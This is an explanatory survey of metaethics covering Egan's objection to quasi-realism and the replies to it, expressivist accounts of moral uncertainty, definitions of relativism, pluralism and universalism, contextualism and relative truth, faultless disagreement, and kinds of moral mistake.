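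Ava's idea of an improvement may change as she improves. Bex-Priestley illustrates this with a series of imaginary people. You may admire Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive than you, but Irene may see room for improvement in herself and admire Jon, who admires Karen. The series might end with Edna, who is content with her outlook, or it might go on for ever or return to Irene. To apply Blackburn's account, then, Ava has to ask whether her view would survive a series of changes, each of which she would endorse at the time.

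### Egan's objection

A view is stable if its holder would keep it through every such series of changes. Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn's account fails for stable views.

1. On Blackburn's account, my view is mistaken only if some course of improvements would lead me to give it up.
2. If my view is stable, no course of improvements would lead me to give it up.
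3. So none of my stable views can be mistaken.
4. Other people's stable views can be mistaken.
5. So I have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make.

The fourth step relies on people such as Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. His outlook is perfectly coherent, and no change he would endorse would lead him to abandon it. His view is stable, but we can call it mistaken because we judge it by our standards, not his. When I judge my own stable view, I seem to have only the standards it already satisfies.

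The guarantee covers only my stable views, and I may not know which those are. But it is still odd that I have it merely because I am the one asking. Caligula could claim the same guarantee if he were a quasi-realist, and he and I cannot both be right. Egan turned Blackburn's own phrase against him, calling the quasi-realist unpardonably smug.

### Replies

Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument relies on confusing what someone would regard as an improvement with what is one. A view is stable if it survives every change its holder would regard as an improvement. If the holder's standards are bad, a stable view could still be false.

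The distinction is sound, and it undermines the third step as Egan stated it. But quasi-realists promised to explain what state of mind a person is in when she thinks "my view may be stable and still mistaken". Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn had not done so, and Ridge agrees. Blackburn also remarked that replacing a false belief with the truth would be an improvement. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains doubt as the thought that a view might not survive improvement and then explains improvement partly as getting rid of false views.

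Ridge's own solution depends on the difference between what would happen and what could happen. I am confident that if I dropped my pen it would fall, but I have not ruled out that it could float. Likewise, I may think that no improvement would lead me to give up my view that pleasure is sometimes good in itself, and be sure that a moral saint would not tell me otherwise. I can still leave a tiny chance that he would, which is enough for me to think that I might be mistaken. If somebody is certain that nothing could change her mind, she is dogmatic, and Ridge says that the fault is hers and not the expressivist's.

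This explains how I can coherently be modest about views that I take to be stable, but not how a view of mine could be both stable and mistaken. Gamester makes the point with Ridge's example of a pen. I can think that the pen would fall and that it could fail to fall, but not that it could both fall and fail to fall. On Ridge's account, the possibility that I am mistaken is the possibility that my view is not stable after all. I can say that Caligula's views are stable and mistaken, but I still cannot think this possible of my own.

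Other expressivists accept some asymmetry and argue that it is harmless. Lenman's *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) suggests that a quasi-realist can show others as much humility in moral discussion as he expects from them. According to Gamester, Lenman imagines clever aliens in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as strange and horrible, and sees no point in calling them wrong, because moral argument is for people who are trying to live together. Gamester replies that the aliens might come to Earth, and that some people here might disagree with us just as deeply. Bex-Priestley goes further and accepts that, if expressivism is true, nobody can coherently think that they might be fundamentally mistaken. He counts this as a benefit because it protects us from the sceptical thought that we might reason as well as possible and still miss the moral truth.

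Bex-Priestley's position is easier to accept in Caligula's case. I think Caligula is worse placed than I am because he lacks sensitivity, a lack I could object to in anyone, including myself. The position is harder to accept if the other person is as informed, imaginative and coherent as I am, because then the only thing that favours my view is that it is mine.

Gamester's solution is to give the other person's outlook the same weight. Roughly, a moral view is determinately correct if the improvements lead to it from every reasonable starting point. A starting point is reasonable if I would accept it as reasonable after improving my own outlook. If two reasonable people would reach opposite stable views, neither view is determinately correct. Gamester compares such cases to borderline ones. Tapping someone on the shoulder is permissible and punching them is not, but there may be no exact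 amount of force at which the contact becomes impermissible.

This removes the smugness, but on Gamester's account, if thoughtful people could permanently disagree about euthanasia or eating meat, those questions would have no determinate answer. Gamester doubts that such disagreement is common, and suspects that people who think eating meat is permissible are missing something that proper reflection could reveal. He also points out that a realist has to say that, in such a disagreement, one of two equally reasonable people is cut off from the truth and cannot find out. A realist may accept that as an unpleasant possibility. Ordinary people can apparently make sense of it, so quasi-realists who rule it out have not fully matched ordinary moral thought.

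Beddor explains "I might be mistaken" without appealing to improvement. When Ava says that it might be raining, she expresses some degree of confidence that it is raining. On Beddor's analysis, when she says that eating meat might not be wrong, she expresses some degree of confidence that it is not wrong. "I might be mistaken" expresses her lack of certainty, whatever the subject. This avoids Egan's objection, because Ava can suppose that her view would survive every improvement and still not be certain of it. It also avoids a difficulty that Schroeder raised for Blackburn, because expressivists insist that "it is not wrong to eat meat" is not a statement about what Ava would disapprove of if she were wiser, and it would be strange if adding "might" turned it into one.

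This is probably the best of the replies, because it treats doubt about morality like doubt about anything else. But it depends on attitudes being able to involve uncertainty. Ridge's reply does too, and he describes his aim as reducing Egan's problem to the problem of explaining that uncertainty.

### Being unsure and caring little

Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral views vary both in how sure a person is that an act is wrong and in how wrong she thinks it is. She may be certain that telling a white lie is slightly wrong, but only half convinced that eating meat is very wrong. Disapproval seems to vary only in strength, so if its strength represents how wrong she thinks an act is, nothing is left to represent how sure she is. Smith added that views differ in how easily new information would change them, which expressivists must also explain.

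The extra structure that Schroeder used to solve the negation problem can help here. If thinking an act wrong is approving of blaming people for it, then the approval and the blame can each vary in strength. Sepielli proposed in 2012 that the severity of the blame corresponds to how wrong the act seems, and the strength of the approval to how sure the person is that it is wrong.

| | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
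| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nearly sure** | Strong approval of mild blame | Strong approval of severe blame |
| **Half sure** | Moderate approval of mild blame | Moderate approval of severe blame |

This separates uncertainty from weak concern, but approval differs from confidence in other ways. If Ava is 80 per cent sure that eating meat is wrong, she should be 20 per cent sure that it is not. But a person who strongly wants to go to a party can also strongly want to stay at home. Beddor therefore replaces approval with planning, since it is incoherent to plan both to go and to stay. Plans could come in degrees if a plan is a kind of belief about what one will do. Ava's plan to blame meat-eaters would then be 80 per cent confidence that she will, provided that it also guides her towards doing so. A plan could also be a set of dispositions, which can be stronger or weaker. Ava would then display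 them in 80 per cent of the relevant situations.

Treating plans as beliefs explains the arithmetic best. But it moves expressivists back towards cognitivism, even though the beliefs are about Ava and not about wrongness. Both versions also have trouble with people whose plans do not match their moral confidence. A mother might fully intend to scold her son for swearing while wondering whether swearing is really wrong. Beddor finds such combinations puzzling and says that, if they are coherent, they are a problem for every expressivist, which is true but does not make the problem smaller.

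Expressivists have more trouble explaining the doubt that Egan asked about, which no further information or reflection would remove. Beddor compares it to indecision. Ava might know everything relevant about becoming a surgeon or a philosopher and still feel torn. But someone torn between careers need not think that one of them is the right choice and that she may miss it. Ava does seem to think that there is a right answer about eating meat and that she may miss it. If expressivists can explain only the indecision, they have explained something close to moral doubt but not all of it, and a realist can say that the rest is Ava's thought that she might be wrong about a fact.

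### The witches and the oracle

Expressivists can account for many everyday mistakes without settling any of this. In the witch case, an expressivist who opposes the executions can call the community's view false and trace it to the false belief about curses. Members of the community can also say "we might be mistaken" and mean something that evidence could settle.

Now suppose they would go on executing people merely for trying to curse their neighbours. The expressivist can still call their view false, because she opposes it. But she may not be able to point to a fault they would recognise, and they would call her view false too.

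The fourth case shows why we should not define a mistaken view as one that would not survive improvement. An expressivist who agrees with the oracle's follower that honesty is required will call his view true. Yet if the follower learned that the oracle was a fraud, he would lose his only reason for the view and might give it up, in which case the definition would make it both true and mistaken. Blackburn avoids this result because he used instability to explain self-doubt and declined to say what error consists in. His account fits the follower, who, if he begins to suspect the oracle, can sensibly wonder whether he is wrong about honesty even though he is not.

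The expressivist can therefore say that the man's view is true but his reason for it is bad, just as someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief for a bad reason. He also need not lose his view permanently. Once he stops relying on the oracle, he may notice what lies do to people who trust him and come to think that this is why honesty is required. On Gamester's account, what matters is where a course of improvements eventually leads, so a period in which he thinks lying is permissible would not count against the view that it is wrong.

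## Relativism, pluralism and universalism defined

Deciding whether "polygamy is wrong" can be true does not settle how many moralities are correct. Realists and error theorists agree that it is the kind of sentence that can be true, but realists usually think that one morality is correct and error theorists think that none is. People who compare moralities to sets of instructions can still ask whether one set is better than the others. Useful definitions of relativism, pluralism and universalism have to work for all three groups.

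### Counting the correct moralities

The simplest classification depends only on how many moralities are "true or most justified".

| How many moralities are true or most justified? | Position |
| --- | --- |
| None | Nihilism |
| Exactly one | Universalism |
| More than one, but not all | Pluralism |
| All | Extreme relativism |

The wording comes from Wong's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, which adapts it from Harman. Metaethical relativism denies that there is a single such morality. It includes both extreme relativism and Wong's own position, that more than one morality meets the standard but not every morality does. Pluralists in this sense are therefore metaethical relativists too. Many people use "relativism" only for the view that anything goes, so it is easy to assume that anyone who rejects that view must be a universalist.

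Read literally, "there is no single true morality" is also correct if no morality is true, so an error theorist would count as a relativist. Harman excluded such sceptics, because his relativist holds that conflicting moral judgements can both be correct, while the sceptic thinks that neither is. The usual evidence against universalism does not show whether there are several true moralities or none. J. David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, available online from LibreTexts, rests the case for relativism on two observations: people live by incompatible moral norms, and nobody has managed to show that one set is valid for everyone. Velleman accepts that this does not prove that no morality is universally valid. He then asks whether any morality would be valid if none were universally valid. An error theorist could accept both observations and answer no.

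An extreme relativist has to think that every morality is correct. People sometimes describe extreme relativism as the view that all moralities are equal, but moralities would also be equal if none had any merit.

To count toward pluralism, correct moralities must also give incompatible answers to some question. If one morality is wholly true, a shorter version that leaves out its views on promises is wholly true as well, but that would not be pluralism.

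Some authors count judgements instead of moralities. In *Cultural Relativism*, Tilley (2000) defines universalism as the thesis that some moral judgements are valid for everyone. A cultural relativist, in his sense, denies this but thinks that every culture has some judgements that are valid for it. Suppose someone thinks that gratuitous cruelty is wrong everywhere, but that several moralities that forbid it are equally correct even though they conflict about family life. She is a universalist by Tilley's definition and a pluralist if we count correct moralities. Wong, David Copp and Philippa Foot all combine shared limits with some variety in this way, so a reader who sees universalism called true or false needs to know which definition the author is using.

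### Why the definition includes "or most justified"

Wong added "or most justified" to allow for the possibility that moralities cannot be true or false. Orders and advice can still be more or less justified. "Close the windows" is good advice when a storm is coming and poor advice on a hot, still night. If moralities resemble advice, we can still ask which is most justified. Without the extra words, a prescriptivist who thought one morality far better than all others would count as a relativist merely because she did not call it true.

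Counting the true moralities can give a different answer from counting the most justified ones. A detective may have equally good evidence against two suspects and still be sure that only one of them did it. Likewise, a realist may think that the evidence supports two moralities equally but that only one is true. He is a universalist who does not know which morality is correct. The sensible reading is to count true moralities if moralities can be true, and the most justified ones if they cannot.

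A "most justified" morality must also meet some minimum standard of justification, since even a nihilist could admit that one morality is slightly less arbitrary than the rest. Several moralities could be most justified, either because they tie or because there is no common scale on which to rank them, and pluralism covers both cases. The definition does not specify what justifies a morality, so two people who accept it can still disagree about how many moralities are most justified. For instance, one may ask what fully informed people would choose, while the other asks what meets human needs.

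### Truth-aptness and the number of correct moralities

The count and the dispute about truth-aptness are separate, as the main positions show.

| Position | Are moral views truth-apt? | How many moralities are correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error theory | Yes | None |
| Moral realism | Yes | Usually exactly one |
| Group relativism | Yes, relative to a group's standards | Several or all |
| Hare's prescriptivism | Not in any full sense | Possibly several on his 1963 argument, one if his 1981 argument succeeds |
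| Expressivism | Not in any substantial sense | The theory alone does not fix a number |

Realism alone does not guarantee a single correct morality, and the Moral Twin Earth objection was partly that Boyd's theory would allow two.

Expressivism and its ancestors are the hardest theories to place, and authors classify them differently. Tilley treats Ayer's emotivism as a clear example of nihilism, because it makes moral statements valid for nobody. Harman points out that an emotivist could accept metaethical relativism, because two people's attitudes can differ even if neither has false beliefs or has reasoned badly. Allan (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Meta-ethical Theories*, puts emotivism and prescriptivism under pluralism. To classify a theory, Allan imagines a world inhabited only by ideal moral agents, as the theory describes them, and counts the moral systems they would accept. Ideal prescriptivists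 could disagree even about whether to prescribe "shut all doors" or "keep all doors open".

Allan also classifies error theory as pluralism, which shows a fault in the test. An error theorist has no moral reason to favour one system over another, but she does not think that several are correct. Allan's scale runs from one correct system to many, so it leaves out the view that no system is correct.

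The disagreement about emotivism comes from different ideas of what makes a morality correct. If a morality has to match moral facts, an emotivist will say that none is correct. If it only has to survive full information and good reasoning, she may say that several are. When she speaks as someone with moral views of her own, she will reject whatever conflicts with them. A quasi-realist can say that exactly one morality is true, using "true" in the minimal sense, and mean it as a firm statement of her own commitments. So an expressivist who says how many moralities are correct should also state which standard she is using.

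### Universal prescriptions

Hare held that moral judgements are universal prescriptions, but this does not make him a universalist. In the third case, one family might prescribe that adult children everywhere put their parents' needs before their own plans, and the other that they be free to follow their own plans. These prescriptions conflict, but both are universal in Hare's sense. Neither names a particular person, and each family may accept its own whatever position it imagines itself in, including that of the neglected parent or the thwarted child.

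Hare's requirement concerns which cases a prescription covers, while universalism is a claim about how many sets of such prescriptions are correct. As Harman notes, an emotivist who accepts metaethical relativism can consistently apply his own principles to everyone.

Some relativists reject the requirement. Frankena objected that they violate it when they say that an act can be right for one person and wrong for another in a similar situation. Harman replied that if most people's use of moral words presupposes the requirement, relativists can revise their usage, as Einstein revised the use of "simultaneous". Harman keeps part of the requirement, holding that if an act would be wrong for someone else, it would be wrong for him in a similar situation. But an act that would be wrong for him may not be wrong for someone else, because that person may not accept the part of Harman's morality that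 makes it wrong.

### Truth relative to a group

Many metaethical relativists also hold that moral truth is relative to a group. In *Relativism*, Stojanovic separates this claim from the claim that there is no single universal morality, and argues that neither entails the other.

Even if moral claims could not be true or false, or people had no words for right and wrong, there might still be no single correct morality. A claim's truth can also be relative even when only one standard is the right one to use. For example, "There has been life on Mars" may be false now and true in a thousand years, but anyone assessing it today should use the present time. A theologian who thought that moral claims are true only relative to some code, and that God's is the only correct code, would accept both relative truth and universalism.

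Relative truth helps a pluralist or an extreme relativist avoid a contradiction. To call a judgement true is normally to agree with it, so someone who calls both "abortion is wrong" and "abortion is not wrong" true seems to disagree with herself. Stojanovic's comparison with motion shows how to avoid this. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the buildings around it and moving relative to the Sun, and nobody needs to decide whether it is really moving. Similarly, a relativist can say that abortion is wrong relative to one morality and not wrong relative to another. Critics answer that "wrong relative to this morality" only describes a code, so even people who reject the code can accept it, whereas "wrong" is supposed to tell people what to do. The relativist may reply that a group member who says "wrong for us" to another member is telling them what to do.

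But relativists must say which group's standards apply, since a person may belong to a nation that accepts abortion and a church that forbids it. If majority opinion sets the standard, a dissident is wrong by definition. A relativist can instead appeal to the group's most basic standards, in which case most members could misunderstand what their own morality requires. Or she can appeal to the standards that reasonable, well-informed members would accept, but then it is unclear why reasonable, well-informed outsiders should not count too. A relativist who includes them is close to universalism.

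Relative truth also leaves open whether every group's standards count as a genuine morality. Stojanovic discusses societies that require the genital cutting of girls. Even if a society requires the practice, it does not follow that some genuine morality permits it. A relativist can be a pluralist by excluding some sets of norms, for whatever reason she thinks good, while an extreme relativist accepts every set, including a serial killer's.

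### Whose standards count

Suppose a woman whose society forbids polygamy tells a man whose society permits it that his polygamous marriages are wrong. According to appraiser relativism, whether a moral judgement is true depends on the standards of the person making it, so she is right, and so are his neighbours when they call his marriages permissible. According to agent relativism, it depends on the standards of the person being judged, so his neighbours are right and she is mistaken.

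Agent relativism normally yields one correct verdict on each act, whoever is judging. That makes it hard to distinguish from a universalism whose single principle is that everyone should follow the norms of their own society. In Harman's driving example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France because both are subject to the principle that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. For Harman, two people are subject to different moral demands at the deepest level only if the difference can't be explained by a further moral demand on both of them, combined with the differences in their situations.

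One could object that there must always be such an explanation, since otherwise the difference would be arbitrary. Harman answers that the explanation need not be a moral one. It may be rational for one person to accept a demand but not for the other, because they started with different commitments. Harman assumes that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or fail to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some similar defect. He concludes that the moral demand not to kill may not apply to some professional criminals. Anyone who finds this conclusion incredible has a reason to reject the assumption.

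### Contextualism and relative truth

Contextualists think that what people state by calling an act wrong depends on the moral standards relevant when they speak. They think moral words resemble "tall" and "I" in this respect. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, so what people mean by calling him tall depends on the comparison they have in mind. Philosophers commonly attribute contextualism to Harman and James Dreier, although Harman offered it as an account of how relativists should speak, not of what everyone already means. One attraction of the view is that it explains why moral judgements tend to motivate people. If a person uses "wrong" to refer to what violates her own standards, she will usually try to avoid what she calls wrong.

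Defenders of relative truth, such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, think that a moral statement stays the same and only its truth varies. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, allows truth to depend on the context of the person assessing a claim as well as that of the person making it. He did not develop this into a theory of moral words, but others have applied his idea to them. Stojanovic distinguishes it from a more moderate relativism, on which the speaker's standards always determine whether a claim is true. If a speaker from a society that forbids euthanasia says that it is wrong, the claim is true on the moderate view, even when a listener from a society that accepts euthanasia assesses it. On MacFarlane's view, the claim can be false as assessed by that listener.

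| View | What the speaker states | Is the statement true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextualism | Euthanasia violates the speaker's moral standards | Yes, whoever assesses it |
| Moderate relativism | Euthanasia is wrong | Yes, because the speaker's standards decide |
| Assessment relativism | Euthanasia is wrong | True as the speaker assesses it, false as the listener assesses it |

These theories explain how a moral claim could be true by one set of standards and false by another, but none of them determines how many moralities are correct. Someone who adopts any of them still has to decide which sets of standards are acceptable.

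### Faultless disagreement

In *Faultless disagreement*, Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes it is not so, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel thinks that most people believe such disagreements occur, and that the intuition is strongest about matters of taste, such as whether carrots are delicious.

If a mistake is only careless or biased reasoning, a realist can accept that the two families disagree faultlessly, since careful people sometimes reach false beliefs. Relativists need the stronger claim that neither family's belief is false by the standards that apply to it. Harman also excluded borderline cases. Two people can reasonably differ about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and a universalist can admit that some moral questions are vague in the same way.

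Contextualism easily explains how both families could be right, but it seems to remove their disagreement. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) imagines saying that withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong while Alastair says that it is. If each is talking about his own standards, they are like one person who says "I live in Colorado" and another who says "I do not live in Colorado". Both can be right without disagreeing. MacFarlane, in *Relativism and Disagreement*, describes this loss of disagreement as the relativist's central objection to contextualism.

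One contextualist reply is that people who argue about right and wrong may usually mean standards that they share, just as two people in different parts of a house can disagree about whether a lost document is "here" if both mean the house. Harman similarly suggests that relativists who argue about cruelty to animals presuppose a common morality, and that they should stop making unqualified claims if they find that they have none. These replies explain arguments within a community, but not arguments between people who know that their basic standards differ and go on arguing.

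Another reply uses Stevenson's idea of disagreement in attitude. Even if the two statements are compatible, one person wants the troops to stay and the other wants them to leave. But then the disagreement lies only in their opposed wishes, and Stevenson thought this favoured his own theory. A contextualist could instead accept that the disagreement disappears and propose relativism as a reform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would then be saying how people should think of moral truth, and could no longer claim to describe what they already believe.

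Relative truth seems to explain disagreement better, because one person accepts exactly what the other rejects, but this is not enough for disagreement. Dreier imagines Dolly Madison, the wife of an early American president, saying that the United States had never had a black president. Her claim was true in her time, and someone who denies it today is also right, but they do not disagree. MacFarlane, in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, argues that standards of assessment supply the missing element. Each party to a disagreement can assess the other's claim by her own standards and find it inaccurate, whereas nobody today would assess Madison's claim by today's date.

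This gives each party a reason to reject what the other says, but not obviously a reason to care. If both know that neither has made an error by her own standards, they seem to be left arguing about which standards to live by, and that looks like a clash of attitudes again. Dreier shows that contextualism, Gibbard's expressivism and relative truth can use nearly the same formal machinery, which links a moral sentence to different contents for different moral outlooks or plans. The machinery therefore cannot explain why two people disagree. Each theory needs a further account of what makes two states of mind conflict, which expressivists also needed to solve the negation problem.

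Pluralists can proceed without that account. For the count, two moralities conflict if a person cannot follow both, as when one requires a daughter to stay with her sick father and the other requires her to take up a post abroad.

### Williams's relativism of distance

Bernard Williams thought that some outlooks are too remote for us to judge as just or unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished real confrontations, in which people could adopt the other outlook without losing their grip on reality, from notional ones, in which they know about it but could not live by it. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. When another outlook is a real option, he thought relativism unhelpful because it discourages the appraisal people need to decide whether to adopt it. His position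 does not fit in the fourfold count, because it concerns when moral appraisal is appropriate, not how many moralities are correct. One objection is that our inability to become samurai seems no reason to doubt that a samurai who killed a peasant for an insult acted unjustly. Williams could reply that this verdict has no use, since we are not deciding whether to live that way, but it may still be correct.

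### Exceptionless rules, circumstances and conflicting values

Universalism is often confused with other doctrines. Wong avoids calling it "absolutism" because many people use that word for the view that some rules, such as "never lie", have no exceptions. Utilitarians are universalists, but they usually allow lying when it has the best consequences. A person can also be both an absolutist about lying and a pluralist, if she thinks that her community's morality forbids every lie and that another community's morality, which allows kind lies, is just as correct.

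Universalism allows people to behave differently. Harman notes that customs of politeness, property and family responsibility can change what people ought to do while the underlying principle stays the same. So a universalist may think that two societies' different rules about greeting guests are both correct ways of showing respect.

The word "pluralism" is even more ambiguous. Isaiah Berlin used it for the view that there are many objective values, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, which conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. He thought some values were universal and rejected the label "relativism". This view, called value pluralism, is about what a morality has to take into account, not about how many moralities are correct, so a universalist can believe that liberty and equality are both valuable and that one correct morality recognises both.

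Frankena, for example, was a pluralist about basic moral principles. Allegri (2024), in *Pluralism and Relativism in Ethics*, describes Frankena's theory as having two such principles, one of doing good and preventing harm and one of justice, with no fixed order between them. Frankena did not think justice always comes first, because a small injustice may be better than a great evil, and he knew of no formula that would settle every conflict. He still rejected metaethical relativism, because he thought people who were fully informed, impartial and clear-headed would agree.

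Berlin's view somewhat challenges universalism. If there is no correct way to rank liberty against equality, two societies could balance them differently without either being mistaken. A universalist can deny this and insist that one balance is better even if nobody can tell which, though Berlin found that implausible in many cases. Alternatively, she can accept that both balances are permissible. Allegri goes a little further and defends a moderate relativism, on which most moral questions have one correct answer but good reasoning sometimes supports conflicting ones. It is not obvious how this differs from saying that the correct morality leaves some choices open.

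### One permissive morality or two correct ones

Suppose neither family in the third case is doing anything unacceptable. We could say there are two correct moralities, one that puts duty to parents first and one that puts personal freedom first. Or we could say there is one correct morality, which permits people to live either way. The first description is pluralist and the second is universalist, so counting correct moralities is useful only if the two descriptions differ in more than words.

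They do differ if the families judge each other. Suppose a daughter in the freedom-first family takes a job abroad while her father is ill, and the other family says she acted wrongly. If a single correct morality permits her choice, this verdict is false. If the freedom-first family says nobody ought to give up a career for a parent, that is false as well. Then neither family's morality is wholly correct, and the correct one is a third that is more permissive than both. A pluralist who thinks both moralities are correct as they stand has to accept that each family's verdict on the other is correct in some relative sense, which raises difficulties about disagreement.

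If each family makes claims only about its own members, the descriptions differ much less. "We put our parents first" does not conflict with "we don't", so the universalist can say that one morality lets families settle the matter for themselves. Martha Nussbaum, who defends a single account of human good based on Aristotle, allows for variety in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that a virtue sometimes has more than one correct conception, and that a community's practices may determine how its members should understand that virtue.

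Permission may not be enough, however, because a pluralist might say that a daughter in the parents-first family ought to stay. The universalist can match this verdict with the principle that people ought to follow their own family's ranking, just as they ought to follow the local rule of the road. The two theories then agree about what everyone should do but explain it differently. The universalist says the daughter ought to stay because of her family's ranking and a general duty to respect such rankings, while the pluralist says she ought to stay because her father needs her, and that no deeper moral principle connects her duty with the other daughter's freedom.

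Harman's test separates these explanations in principle, but it can be hard to apply. If a pluralist sets limits on acceptable moralities, a critic can reply that those limits are the one correct morality, which leaves the details to each society. The success of that reply depends on whether the limits are moral requirements on people or only conditions a code must meet to work as a morality. "Do not torture anyone" is plainly a moral requirement, but "A code must enable people to cooperate" is less clearly one, because it describes what a code is for and does not tell any individual what to do.

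## How a moral view can be mistaken, and which disagreements survive correction

Two conflicting moralities might stop conflicting if their followers got their facts right. The witch-hunters and their critics would probably agree then, but the two families might not. Many arguments about whether one morality is correct therefore depend on what counts as a mistake, and on how much disagreement would remain if nobody made any.

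### Kinds of mistake

Gimbel and Stern, in *Moral Mistakes, Lapses in Judgment, and Fuck-ups*, sort wrongful acts by where the person went wrong, and much of their scheme also fits moral views. They call an act an error of fact if it would have been acceptable had one of the agent's beliefs been true. In one of their examples, a guest at a college party hears the college president insist on driving home drunk, so she lets the air out of the tyres of the car in the president's parking space, not knowing that the president has lent the space to the caterer. Her principle that people should stop drunk drivers is sound, and so is her inference about the car.

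Reasoning can fail even when the facts are right. The promise-breaker who exempts himself is inconsistent. Gimbel and Stern also describe a libertarian who starts from the reasonable idea that autonomy is valuable and concludes that nobody should ever help anyone. His conclusion comes from a bad argument rather than a strange basic standard, since most help does not take away anyone's autonomy.

Bias and lack of imagination are harder to identify. A judge may know that he is sentencing a man to ten years of solitary confinement without ever having pictured one of those years. He has no false belief, but many philosophers would say that something is wrong with how he reached his verdict. The role of emotion is disputed. Anger can cloud people's judgement, but compassion can help them notice what matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the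 common view that emotion distorts moral judgement may need qualifying.

People can also misread their own moral code. A relativist who thinks moral truth depends on a society's basic standards can say that Americans who defended slavery before the Civil War misunderstood what their own values implied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that relativists could explain abolition as moral progress in this way, but the explanation may not fit every case of progress. If a society's basic standards permitted slavery, members who defended it would not be making this mistake.

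Finally, a basic standard might itself be false. A man might think that the suffering of foreigners does not matter, even though he knows how much they suffer, can picture it vividly, and accepts that they may ignore his suffering.

| Kind of mistake | Example | Who can recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False factual belief | Curses kill | Everyone |
| Bad reasoning or inconsistency | The promise-breaker exempts himself | Everyone, though non-cognitivists have to explain what makes attitudes inconsistent |
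| Bias or lack of imagination | The judge never pictures the punishment | Anyone who thinks moral judgement should be impartial and imaginative |
| Misreading one's own code | People fail to see that their values condemn slavery | Everyone, though someone who rejects the code will not think that the correct reading settles what is right |
| False basic standard | Foreigners' suffering does not matter | Realists and other universalists, and pluralists if the standard falls outside the limits they accept |

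Only a realist can say that the man whose moral standard ignores foreigners has missed a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks. A universalist who is not a realist can say that a better justified standard exists. Quasi-realists can call his standard false, in the minimal sense they give that word. Error theorists reject his critics' standards as well as his, so they cannot use this kind of mistake to distinguish him from his critics.

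A critic can establish a factual mistake without taking a moral side. To show that the party guest was mistaken, the critic only has to find out who owns the car. Gimbel and Stern also count it as a clear mistake when Immanuel Kant says that a bystander must tell a would-be murderer where the victim is hiding, because they think he applied a sound rule against lying to the wrong case. Most readers will agree that Kant was mistaken, but he had not misunderstood the situation. The charge relies on a moral judgement that saving a life matters more here than telling the truth.

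### False verdicts and bad grounds

The party guest should give up her view that she ought to disable that car, because it is false even though she had good grounds for it. The oracle's follower in the fourth case reached a true verdict on bad grounds, so he only needs a better reason for his view.

Showing that someone's reason for a moral view is bad therefore doesn't show that the view is false. In the witch case, learning that curses do not kill also shows us that the condemned woman is harmless, which is a reason not to hang her. Learning that the oracle was a fraud gives us no reason for or against being honest.

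A mistaken belief can also hide a moral disagreement. Suppose two people oppose assisted dying, one on principle and the other only because she wrongly believes that most terminal diagnoses are false. If she learned the correct figures, she would change her mind, and they would then disagree. Philosophers usually ask how many disagreements would disappear if people corrected their mistakes, but some new ones would probably appear.

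### The correction test

We can test whether a moral view depends on a non-moral mistake by asking what its holder would think if we replaced their false factual beliefs, supplied any relevant facts they lack, repaired their reasoning, and removed their bias. The witch-hunters would no longer want to execute the woman, and the promise-breaker would have to give something up. The families would probably keep their rankings, which would make their disagreement fundamental.

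Philosophers disagree about whose corrected views matter. For Firth, the reactions of a single ideal observer are decisive, while Brandt started from each person's own attitudes. Brandt's "qualified attitudes", as Doris and Stich (2005) explain in *As a Matter of Fact*, are those a person would have if she were impartial, fully informed about the relevant facts and vividly aware of them, and free from abnormal states of mind such as insanity, fatigue or depression. If everyone's qualified attitudes agreed on a question, the same judgement would be justified for everyone, but if they differed, one person could be justified in a judgement and another in its opposite. Brandt accepted that his theory would then be a form of relativism.

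Michael Smith holds that moral questions have correct answers that people can discover through argument, and he thinks this involves the possibility of agreement. On his view, the right sort of argument would bring fully rational people to the same moral views. If it did not, there would be no objective answer of the kind he describes, so we could not conclude that each side was right by its own lights. Other realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, can say that a moral fact exists even if some ideally rational people would never accept it.

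The ideal conditions are also hard to specify. Fitzpatrick (2014) notes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that if they require something like omniscience, no human could meet them. But if they require only ordinary care and information, widespread disagreement could clearly persist.

### Street's coherent Caligula

Gibbard's Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer, seems unlikely to change even if his mistakes are corrected. Sharon Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, and critics think this refutes her view.

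In *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), Street replies that no actual human being is likely to meet the conditions, because all of Caligula's beliefs and values would have to fit together perfectly. She adds that his reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. The first reply is somewhat reassuring about actual torturers but does not change the verdict on Caligula. The second has some force, because a creature with no trace of affection, boredom or doubt would be much stranger than any real emperor. The second reply is also consistent with Street's view that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, since their reasons depend on their own values.

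A realist can say that Caligula is wrong about a fact. Street replies that if moral truth does not depend on anyone's values, then Caligula cannot find it by reflecting on his, and neither can an equally coherent person who cares only about counting blades of grass. She asks why realists should expect reflecting on their own values to work any better. She compares the possible systems of values to lottery tickets and suggests that realists have probably not drawn the winning one. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we give each ticket the same chance because we know how a lottery works, and nothing requires us to give every system of values the same chance of being true. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but the realist seems to rely on her own moral views when she gives her system higher odds, and Caligula could use his to reach the opposite result.

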